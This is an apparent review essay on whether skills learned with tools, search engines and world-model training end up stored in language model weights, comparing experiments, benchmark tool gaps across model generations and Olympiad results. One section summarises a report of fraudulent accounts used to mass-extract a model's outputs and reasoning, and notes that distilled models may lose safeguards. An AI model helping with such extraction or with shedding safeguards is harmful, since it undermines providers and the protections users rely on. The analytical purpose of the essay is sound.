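An agent that learns to predict its environment may get better at acting for reasons other than the correctness of its predictions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and throwing it away. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read the situation and an action, reasoned about them, and predicted what the game would report next. The standard method rewards the model according to how close its prediction is in meaning to what the game actually reports.

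One control used the same procedure but compared each prediction with a real observation from a different point in the training data. Another ignored the prediction and set the reward by the equivalent of a coin flip. These are the results when the game supplied a list of possible actions:

| Reward during training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
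| No training | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| True observations | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| Coin flips | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% |

Training on the wrong observations made the model's predictions much worse than before training, but it still raised the single-attempt score by 23.1 points, or 89% of the 25.8-point gain from true observations. Training on coin flips produced 73% of that gain. In a second method, the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the next observation. With this method, wrong observations produced 85% of the gain from true ones.

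When the agent had to write its own actions without a list, true observations improved single-attempt success the least, from almost zero to 9.0%, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for coin flips. In ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments, about half of the gain remained after the swap, but every version solved less than 2% of tasks in one attempt.

Much of the improvement seems to come from failing to act less often, repeating fewer actions, and comparing alternatives more often before choosing. With the list of actions available, the untrained model failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps and repeated itself on about a quarter. All three trained versions cut failed actions to less than 20% and repetition to less than 4%. Che and colleagues do not fully explain why random rewards have this effect. Because they tested only models from the Qwen2.5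 family, the effect may not be as strong in other model families.

The controls also change the estimate of how much the model learned about its environment. In ALFWorld, training on true observations raised prediction accuracy by 11.3 points, but training on coin flips raised it by 7.0, so only about 4 points of the gain depended on the observations. In ScienceWorld, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 71.7% with true observations and fell slightly with coin flips. The game's behaviour had clearly entered the weights there, although this knowledge did little to help the model act.

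Che and colleagues did not test ECHO, and their results are weaker evidence against it than against a simple comparison of a model before and after training. ECHO's baseline was trained with the same reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so it should already have many of the general benefits of training. But ECHO's extra term could still improve the agent's habits for reasons unrelated to how accurate its predictions are. For example, Qwen3-8B with ECHO ran out of time on 9.0% of its TerminalBench-2.0 attempts, down from 19.8%. Training a version of ECHO to predict the output of unrelated commands would show whether the true output matters.

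### A model in place of the environment

A model that predicts observations well enough can also stand in for the environment while another model trains. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents two models built for this purpose, the larger of which has 397 billion parameters. They were trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers, search engines and Android phones. They take the history and the agent's latest action, reason about what would happen, and then write the environment's response.

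The Qwen team trained agents by reinforcement learning in simulated environments and reported larger gains than from real environments alone. One advantage of simulation is that researchers can make agents practise on problems that real environments rarely produce. For example, they can instruct the simulator to behave like a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so that a large installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking.

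The team also warmed up the agent itself with world-model training and found that this improved results on seven benchmarks. Che and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to compare such an agent with a copy warmed up on mismatched observations.

In the simulated environments, a second model replaces the tool and uses its own weights to produce the replies. This works better when a reply depends on computation than when it depends on outside information. The model can often work out what a short program would print, but when it simulates a search engine, it can return only what it learned in training, what its instructions contain, or what it makes up.

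## Search engines and the facts a model can hold

The question is what a model trained with a search engine keeps once the engine is removed. In an example from *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the model was asked where Clara Novello's father was born. It searched once and learned that her father was the musician Vincent Novello, then searched for his birthplace and found London.

After many such searches, the model might remember that Vincent Novello came from London, keep the habit of splitting a question like this into two, or become better at recalling facts it had stored before the training began. Only the first would mean that a fact had passed from the search engine into the weights. Better recall would be elicitation, and a model can practise splitting questions without a search engine.

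### Masking the retrieved passages

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5 models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each search returned three passages, which a loss mask left out of training. The model earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the reference answer. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores on seven sets of factual questions:

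| Training | Search when tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 18.1% |
| None | Passages supplied with the question | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | No | 27.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with search, passages masked | Yes | 43.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with search, passages not masked | Yes | 34.3% |

Even without search or passages, the control run gained 9.5 points over the untrained model. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, since an exact match requires a short answer in the expected words. The search-trained model scored 12.7 points higher than the untrained model did when given passages, so it had learned something about how to search and use the results.

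Removing the mask on retrieved text lowered performance by 8.8 points, but the experiment tested an unusual way of learning that text, so it doesn't show that learning it is harmful in general. Without the mask, reinforcement learning treats a passage as if the model had written it, so training makes the passage more likely after a good attempt and less likely after a bad one, even if every word in it is true. Ordinary next-token training would make it more likely in both cases. ECHO added a small next-token term for terminal output, and its agents improved.

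Both versions could also search during the test, so the ablation shows that the mask helps a model search, but not whether the unmasked model stored more of the retrieved text in its weights.

### A language model in place of the search engine

Sun and colleagues replaced the search engine during training with a second language model that simulated one, mainly to save money. A run of about 64,000 searches would have cost $587 with Google but cost about $71 with a 14-billion-parameter simulator. They first fine-tuned the simulator to write in the style of real search results. It wrote five short documents for each query, and changing one word in its instructions made them either useful or deliberately unhelpful.

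The share of unhelpful results rose during training. At step i of m, the probability of an unhelpful result was

p = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3,

where p₀ and p₁ are the starting and final probabilities. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model these were 0 and 75%, so the probability was only 25% halfway through and tripled in the second half.

The simulator's instructions also contained the question and its correct answer, so its documents could include facts that neither model had stored. Other details in the documents could be wrong. When the question was who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, one "useful" document correctly named Tom Dumoulin but put Geraint Thomas, who won the race, in third place. A model trained to predict these documents would learn the errors too. Sun and colleagues masked the documents during training, and removing the mask lowered a 3-billion-parameter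 Llama model's score from 36.1% to 34.5%.

The models trained to search used Google when tested. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with simulated documents averaged 40.9%, compared with 39.5% for a copy trained with Google and 27.2% for one that trained and answered without search. A model can evidently learn to use a search engine without training with a real one. But because Google supplied the facts during the test, these scores don't show whether the model remembered anything from the simulated documents.

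### Models that write their own search results

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside source. In self-search reinforcement learning (SSRL), the model writes a query, then writes the search results itself, and continues until it answers. The reward depends mainly on whether the answer is correct, and slightly on whether the model followed the format. The table gives average scores on six sets of questions. In the last column, real search results replaced up to three of the model's own.

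| | Before training | After, no search | After, real search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7% | 35.2% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% | 43.1% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.7% | 26.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 30.2% | 47.9% |

Without search, the smaller Llama model slightly outscored versions trained with Search-R1 and ZeroSearch, which scored 32.6% and 34.0% using Google. The Qwen models did less well without search. On the same six sets, ZeroSearch's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged about 38% with Google, while self-search reached 30.2% without it. Llama models were also better than Qwen models at self-search before training, so the result seems to depend on what each model had already stored.

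The gains are very unlikely to have come from facts missing from the weights. No outside source supplied any text, and a reward can only strengthen an answer the model has already written. Rewarding a lucky guess could add a fact, but the test and training questions were different. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues trained on the test questions but used the model's most common answer in place of the correct one. The smaller Llama model's score rose to 56.1%, again without any new information.

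Some of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in general. Llama models trained to reason without the self-search format scored 26.5% and 38.6%, so self-search added 8.7 and 4.5 points. The comparison is not exact because the smaller model's control scores are identical to those in *ZeroSearch*, which used a different reward and, by default, a different algorithm.

Fan and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the starting model write the search results. Training collapsed, and the two Llama models finished at about 22%, close to where they had started. This suggests that much of the gain came from the search results the trained model wrote, although the collapse could have lowered the scores for other reasons.

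Another argument for stored knowledge relies on repeated sampling. In 1,024 attempts, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.2% of the two-step questions in Bamboogle correctly at least once. Lucky guesses weaken this evidence. If the answer is a country, a model that guesses at random among 200 countries has a 99.4% chance of naming the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Taking the model's most common answer gave only small improvements, so the right answer was often not the most common one.

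Search agents from 2026 can also answer many questions without searching, even when the questions were meant to require it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of a set of difficult browsing questions within four attempts without search. When the agent could search but the results never included supporting evidence, it solved 8.0%. The agents had apparently been using search partly to confirm answers they already knew, and abandoned those answers when they couldn't confirm them. The scores don't show how the answers got into the weights, which could have happened through pretraining, leaked test questions or training with search.

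### Whether documents read in training stay in the weights

To test directly whether a model retains retrieved facts, researchers need facts that it could not already have known. In *SE-Bench*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such facts by renaming 268 functions in NumPy, a common Python library. The function that computes a mean, for example, became "kocito". They rewrote the documentation to match and asked Qwen3-8B to solve simple programming tasks with the renamed functions. They supplied the documentation with each training task, so the model did not have to search for it, but the model read it much as it would read a search result.

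Without the documents, the untrained model solved nothing, even in 64 attempts. With them, it solved 85.3% of the single-function tasks at least once. Yuan and colleagues then trained copies of the model in several ways and tested them without the documents:

| Training | Single-function tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Imitation, documents in the input | 0% |
| Imitation, documents removed from the input | 39.6% |
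| Reinforcement learning, with or without documents in the input | 0% |
| Imitation without documents, then reinforcement learning | 54.4% |

The two imitation runs used the same solutions, which the model had written with the documents in its context. The runs differed only in whether the documents stayed in the context during training. Without them, the model had to produce a function's name from its weights because it could no longer copy the name from the documents.

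The copy trained without documents also did better when both copies had documents in the test, so its advantage was not just a result of being tested with the kind of prompt it had trained on. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure of reinforcement learning partly to clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, and partly to the penalties on failed attempts. After training by imitation had stored the names in the weights, however, reinforcement learning added 14.8 points. That fits the SSRL results, in which reinforcement learning improved the model's use of what its weights already held.

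Search-R1 trains models by reinforcement learning with the retrieved passages still in the input, which is the less favourable way to get them to remember facts. Its models probably remember few of the facts they retrieved. However, SE-Bench's invented names are an extreme case, and a model may learn ordinary facts more easily.

Developers can train a model to retain the facts it looks up. The method in *R1-Searcher++* (2025) rewrites successful search attempts as if the model had recalled the retrieved information, then adds a loss term for learning the rewritten text. Tool traces for vision and mathematics are rewritten in a similar way. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B to imitate a version of itself with extra information raised its score on science questions, tested without that information, from 49.9% to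 66.3%. The baseline is the model before this training, so some of the gain may come from ordinary practice.

The wording of the training text also matters. In experiments with invented facts, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that training on a bare statement taught Qwen3 models to recite the fact but not to use it well. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting and using from 27.4 points to 5.4.

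### How many facts fit in the weights

Even with ideal training, weights can store only so much. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove this by counting. Each fact in their analysis consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A model with P parameters of b bits each can be in at most 2^(bP) different states. To be able to learn any possible set of facts, it needs at least one state for each set. With N names, and Vₐ possible values for attribute a, this requires

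P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ Vₐ,

where the sum runs over the attributes. The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts.

In the experiments, each person had a birthplace with 7 possible values, a birth date with 16,800, an address with 213 and an occupation with 100. Together these take about 31 bits per person (2.8 + 14.0 + 7.7 + 6.6).

A model stores much less knowledge than the number of bits in its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies and measured how much they could recall. After enough training, the models held about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters holds about 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. That is enough to store the four facts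 above about some 450 million people. Storing the same facts about 8 billion people would take about 125 billion parameters.

The estimate of 2 bits per parameter applies when each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, it falls to about 1 bit. If the training text also contains seven times as much junk as useful material, capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures falls by a further factor of 20, though marking the useful text with a special token recovers most of the loss. A later estimate by other researchers, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), is about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 25 billion bits for the same model.

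In search training, the number of exposures to each fact is probably a tighter limit than the model's capacity. A ZeroSearch run makes about 64,000 searches, with five attempts at each question in a training step. Even without the mask, the model would train on most retrieved facts far fewer than 100 times.

### Looking facts up instead

A model that looks facts up does not need more parameters as the number of facts grows. Houliston and colleagues prove this by designing a transformer with at most eight layers. It identifies the requested attribute, copies the name into a database query, and copies the returned value into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes, but not on the number of names or values.

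The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates, that each question and answer fits in the model's input, and that the database always returns the right value. The facts still take up space in the database. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them. The lower limit on the parameters needed to store facts applies to arbitrary facts. If members of a family share an address, for instance, a model can store it once, and in the experiments models needed fewer parameters when facts were related in this way.

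This limit is on how much a model can store, while the one in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* is on how many steps a model can write out.

Houliston and colleagues tested both results on tiny models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters. Models that had to memorize the facts needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact, or roughly 1 bit per parameter. For models that could query a database, the number of parameters needed stopped growing at about 1,000 facts.

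Below 1,000 facts, the models with a database unexpectedly memorized the facts in it and did badly when given a new database. So training with a lookup tool can put facts into the weights, at least when there are few facts and the model sees each one thousands of times. With more facts, learning to write a correct query became easier than memorizing.

The researchers then fine-tuned existing models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as 50,000 facts. Memorizing the facts made the models, especially the smaller ones, worse at choosing a sensible ending for a passage of text. Learning to query a database did almost no damage. Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage partly to limited capacity, but this seems unlikely for the largest model, because 50,000 facts take about 390,000 bits, at 31 bits for every four facts, and 8 billion parameters can hold about 16 billion bits. The damage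 more likely comes from how fine-tuning changes the weights.

### Facts that change after training

More parameters do not help with facts that change after training, such as the answers to Toolformer's date questions. Retraining can add recent facts, but the new weights immediately start to go out of date.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on claims about facts that had changed. Search raised accuracy by amounts ranging from 27.0 points for Qwen3-8B to 42.1 points for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The larger model can hold many more facts but gained more from search, as we would expect if the models' facts were outdated rather than too few.

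Even with search, models sometimes gave outdated answers. When open models answered questions about sport from the short previews in search results, 20.2% of their answers were out of date, compared with only 1 of 48 when they cited a page they had opened. An outdated answer may come from the weights or from an old preview, so these figures don't show how often a stored fact overrode a newer one.

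## What successive model generations show

The experiments so far followed models whose training the researchers controlled or could inspect. Companies that sell models publish benchmark scores for each new generation but few details of its training. If a new model can do without a tool that its predecessor needed, there is usually no public record of how the skill got into the weights. Scores with and without tools can still show whether the gap between them is closing across generations, provided the two tests differ only in the tools.

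### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors created it because leading models already scored above 90% on popular older tests, and they presented it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The questions cover mathematics as well as specialist knowledge, so a code interpreter and a search engine can both raise a model's score.

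Developers often report only one of the two scores. The table below lists scores as percentages. GPT-5's score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and GPT-5 Pro's from SiliconANGLE (2025). *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card, gives both scores for Claude Mythos Preview. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* reproduces DeepSeek's own figures, and the remaining scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

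| | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | – | 42 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 63.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63.6 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |

Only Mythos Preview and the DeepSeek model have both scores. GPT-5 Pro's score is about 17 points higher than GPT-5's, but some of that gap probably comes from GPT-5 Pro's longer reasoning. Without tools, GPT-5 Pro scored 88.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5. OpenAI also notes that it tested earlier models on an older version of HLE.

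The two real gaps are not comparable either. Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and use up to 3 million tokens, with software condensing its history every 50,000. The extra tokens may account for part of its 7.9-point gap. LLM Reference lists another test with the same tools but a limit of 1 million tokens. DeepSeek does not specify which tools its model had.

A search engine can also find the exam's answers. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss HLE and had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript. If Mythos Preview had retrieved an answer from such a source, Anthropic marked it wrong. A developer that took fewer precautions would report a wider gap between scores with and without tools.

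The independent tester Artificial Analysis reports 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. If that test allowed no tools, the gap to the 63.8% in OpenAI's table would be 8.3 points, about the same as for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the testers differ, but it gives no sign that the gap is closing.

### Two OpenAI generations with and without Python

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) has better data because it gives scores with and without tools for two successive generations. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026. GPT-5.6 followed in July in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. BenchCAD tests computer-aided design, and MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images from academic subjects.

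| | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD, GPT-5.5 | 44.4 | 55.8 | 11.4 |
| BenchCAD, GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.6 | 83.4 | 12.8 |
| BenchCAD, GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 78.2 | 15.9 |
| BenchCAD, GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.1 | 73.9 | 10.8 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 2.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 84.6 | 1.6 |

On BenchCAD, Sol scored 14.8 points higher without Python than GPT-5.5 did with it, like the successor in the opening example that no longer needed a calculator. The score with Python rose 27.6 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Better accuracy without Python accounted for 26.2 of those points, and a larger gain from using Python accounted for the other 1.4.

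These figures don't show that Python's contribution moved into the weights. Sol may have been trained on traces in which GPT-5.5 used Python, or on more design problems, or it may be a stronger model overall. Only OpenAI could run the control needed to distinguish these explanations. In the zoom experiments, control runs without the tool produced nearly all of a similar gain in tool-free performance.

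Sol gained more from Python than GPT-5.5 did. Python made up for 21% of GPT-5.5's tool-free failures (11.4 out of 55.6 points) and 44% of Sol's (12.8 out of 29.4). Terra and Luna were almost equally accurate without Python, but Terra was 4.3 points more accurate with it, so models with similar tool-free skill can differ in how well they use the tool.

OpenAI published only one BenchCAD score for GPT-6 Astra, 95.9%. Astra probably had Python, because the same table lists Sol at 83.3%, almost exactly Sol's earlier score with Python. Without a tool-free score for Astra, there is no way to tell whether the gap narrowed in the newest generation.

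### Gaps that close at the ceiling

A tool gap can also close because the model's accuracy without tools approaches 100%. The gap cannot exceed 100 minus the tool-free score. On AIME 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 88.9% without tools and GPT-5 scored 94.6%, so the largest possible gap fell from 11.1 points to 5.4, or less than two of the test's 30 problems.

GPT-5 Pro scored 100% on AIME 2025 with Python, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI GPT-5 Pro Scores 100% on AIME 2025 Math Exam*. In December 2025, The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2* called GPT-5.2 the first model to reach 100% on AIME. Since GPT-5 Pro had already done so with Python, this suggests that GPT-5.2 did it without tools. If so, Python could no longer improve the score, though it might still help on harder problems. Epoch AI also lists a best score of 100% on a mock AIME, up from 91% for GPT-5.

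OpenAI warned in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that AIME results obtained with tools should not be compared directly with those obtained without them. Comparing scores across versions of a test can be just as misleading. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that the model scored 35.4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In July, OpenAI reported a score of 72.5% for the same model on version 2 of the test. Sol's 83% in July was 48 points above GPT‑5.5's April score, but about 10 points above its score on version 2.

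Differences in reasoning effort also make the scores harder to compare. OpenAI tested GPT-5 at high effort, while the scores in the GPT-6 Astra announcement are the best at any effort level. The best scores with and without tools could therefore come from different effort levels.

### Olympiad mathematics from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad seems to be a clearer case of a model learning to work without a tool. Google DeepMind earned a silver-medal score in 2024 with formal proof tools and a gold-medal score in 2025 without them.

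| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Score | 28 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Input | Problems translated by experts | Official problem text |
| Outside tools | Lean and a symbolic engine | None |
| Time | Minutes to three days per problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each and trained its language model on every proof that Lean verified. AlphaZero used the same cycle of search and training to learn chess, where the rules of the game, rather than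 Lean, determine the result.

During the competition, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the contest problems until it found full solutions. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which combined a language model with a symbolic engine, proved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translated version, by adding a point that created several pairs of similar triangles. The two systems' combined score was one point below the gold-medal threshold.

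Training on Lean's verdicts therefore changed AlphaProof's weights. But AlphaProof also used Lean while solving the contest problems, and DeepMind published no score for its language model without Lean.

A year later, Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe three kinds of preparation:

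- reinforcement learning with "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data";
- access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems;
- general hints on how to approach IMO problems.

The phrase "theorem-proving data" leaves open whether Gemini learned from AlphaProof. The data could include AlphaProof's verified proofs rewritten as prose, as other researchers rewrote calls to algebra software, or it could equally consist of proofs written by people. The links DeepMind published run in the other direction, since Gemini translated AlphaProof's training problems and was the basis for AlphaGeometry 2's language model.

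In 2024, DeepMind also tested a Gemini-based natural-language system on that year's IMO problems, saying only that the results "showed great promise". Deep Think may owe more to that system than to AlphaProof. The 2024 and 2025 projects also shared people, including Thang Luong, who led the work on AlphaGeometry 2 and natural-language reasoning in 2024 and the technical direction in 2025. Researchers could therefore have applied what they had learned even if no training data was reused.

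The IMO-specific material appears not to have been essential. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a Deep Think system without it reached the same score. His statement doesn't cover the theorem-proving data used in reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning probably mattered too. The Decoder reports that the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5% on the same problems, while the IMO version had more time to think and explored several solutions in parallel. Some of its improvement may therefore be elicitation.

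OpenAI's result from the same year is the closest thing to a control. Its model scored 35 points without internet access, code or other tools. In a blog post about the Gemini announcement, Willison (2025) notes that it solved the same five problems as Gemini. He quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was focusing on general reasoning in natural language. This makes it less likely that a gold-medal score required data from Lean, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI did not publish its training data, which could have included Lean proofs.

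Lean guarantees that any proof it accepts is valid. Even if Gemini did learn from AlphaProof, its proofs came without that guarantee, and IMO coordinators had to read and grade them.

Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned full marks in 2026, so Olympiad scores can no longer show much improvement.

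### Skills that pass between developers

A model can also acquire skills that originated with a tool by training on another company's model's outputs. Suppose Claude uses Python to multiply 47 by 86 and then explains the answer in prose. A student model trained on that explanation learns from Python's result, even if its developer never ran the program. Cheng and colleagues openly trained Qwen3 models on tool traces from GPT-OSS-120B, which a different developer made.

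In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this secretly and on a much larger scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
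| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. If the response had come from a tool, Claude would have written tool-free reasoning for it, much as SpatialCLI's rewriting model did with tool traces. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, so Claude's judgement could shape a student model that never imitated its text. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

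Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. The report describes this evidence but does not publish the underlying records. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, presents the charges as accusations and places them in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic competes with the three companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

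The numbers are large compared with those in the experiments described earlier. SpatialCLI's biggest tool-free gain came from about 42,000 successful traces. An exchange is probably smaller than a trace, though, because an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task.

Anthropic also claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its report shows that someone collected the data, but not how much it improved the models trained on it. Measuring that would require a control training run without Claude's outputs.

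### Three ways to classify an inherited skill

A skill can count as elicited by one comparison and supplied by another. At least three comparisons are in use:

- **Removal.** Take the tool away from the current model. If the model still succeeds, the tool only elicits the skill.
- **History.** Find out where the skill came from. If the model learned it from text that contained a tool's results, the tool originally supplied it.
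- **Counterfactual.** Compare the model with a control run. If the control also acquires the skill, the tool was unnecessary.

SpatialCLI's 8-billion-parameter student is a good case for comparing them, because Zhou and colleagues published the scores that each one needs. Suppose a company had sold the starting model as one generation and the trained student as the next. On SpatialCLI-Bench, the three comparisons give these results:

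| | Calculation | Points credited to the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Student with tools minus student without (91.3 − 72.7) | 18.6 |
| History | Student minus starting model, both without tools (72.7 − 35.3) | 37.4 |
| Counterfactual | Student minus best control, both without tools (72.7 − 52.7) | 20.0 |

The similarity of 18.6 and 20.0 is a coincidence. Removing the tools measures what the student still cannot do without them, while the other two comparisons count skill the student has already absorbed as part of the tools' contribution.

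The three criteria differ most clearly on the 17.4 points between the starting model and the control. The removal criterion classes this skill as elicited, because the student no longer needs the tools for it. The history criterion classes it as supplied, because the student's training text came from tool traces. The counterfactual criterion does not attribute the gain to the tools, because practice on the tasks alone produced an equal gain. For the next 20.0 points, the history and counterfactual criteria both attribute the gain to the tools, while the removal criterion still classes the skill as elicited.

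Each comparison has a weakness. The historical comparison includes everything the student learned from the traces, even what it would have learned anyway. The counterfactual comparison depends on the control, and SpatialCLI's control did not have the help of the much larger model that rewrote the traces. The removal comparison can make a skill seem to come from the tool when the model already had the skill and training damaged it. For the smaller Qwen3 model that imitated Python traces, Python would appear responsible for solving problems that the original model could solve alone.

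Which comparison to use depends on the decision. An operator who wants to know whether cutting off a model's interpreter will stop it from doing something needs the removal test. The history helps settle disputes over whose work a model was built on, and helps trace inherited errors. For example, if SpatialCLI's depth tool consistently misjudged the distance of shiny objects, the student would probably learn the same mistake. A government deciding whether to restrict access to a tool or to another company's model needs the counterfactual, because a restriction achieves little if developers can reach the same skill without it.

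The removal test shows that Gemini did not need Lean to win its gold medal. The published training details don't establish whether Lean helped the model acquire that skill during training. OpenAI's result suggests that a developer could have reached the same score without Lean, but it doesn't establish whether Gemini would have.

### Safety assessments of one generation

A safety assessment that tests a model without tools does not establish an upper limit on what its successor can do without them, because the successor may train on traces in which the earlier model, or a competitor's model, used those tools. Testing the earlier model with tools gives a better warning but does not establish a limit either. On BenchCAD, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol did better without Python than GPT-5.5 had done with it.

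Dangerous capabilities can change just as quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did. On a test of building exploits for software flaws from the preceding three months, the success rate rose from 5.5% for Sol to 39.0% for Astra. The jump shows how soon an assessment can go out of date, though it does not show a tool's skill entering the weights, because the models were tested as agents.

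Distillation extends the problem to other companies' models. Anthropic argues that a model distilled without permission is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, an assessment of Claude would be weak evidence of the safety of a model trained on Claude's outputs, even if that model had acquired many of the same skills.

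## What internalization does to forecasts

Planners may need to estimate how well models one or two generations ahead will perform with their tools. One common method extends the trend in tool-free scores and adds a fixed bonus for the tool. Another extends the trend in with-tool scores directly. Internalization causes errors in the first method because a skill that moves from the tool into the weights raises the tool-free trend while shrinking the bonus. The second method avoids this problem but has other weaknesses.

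### What published methods assume about the tool

The bonus can be expressed in training compute instead of points. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training, including tool use and better prompts. To compare them, it converts each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the increase in training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one.

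A forecaster who applies such a figure to later models assumes that the tool will be worth the same multiple of compute to each of them. The number of percentage points it adds to their scores can still change. If scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, a fixed multiple of compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor. A tool that multiplies the odds by four raises one model's score from 20% to 50%, but another's only from 90% to 97%. The assumption therefore accounts for the ceiling at 100%, but not for a model that has learned to do some of the tool's work.

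In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) worked from with-tool scores instead. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' Chatbot Arena ratings against release date. These are Elo ratings, like those used in chess, based on people's choices between two models' responses. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into an agent's score on a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well agents repair real software.

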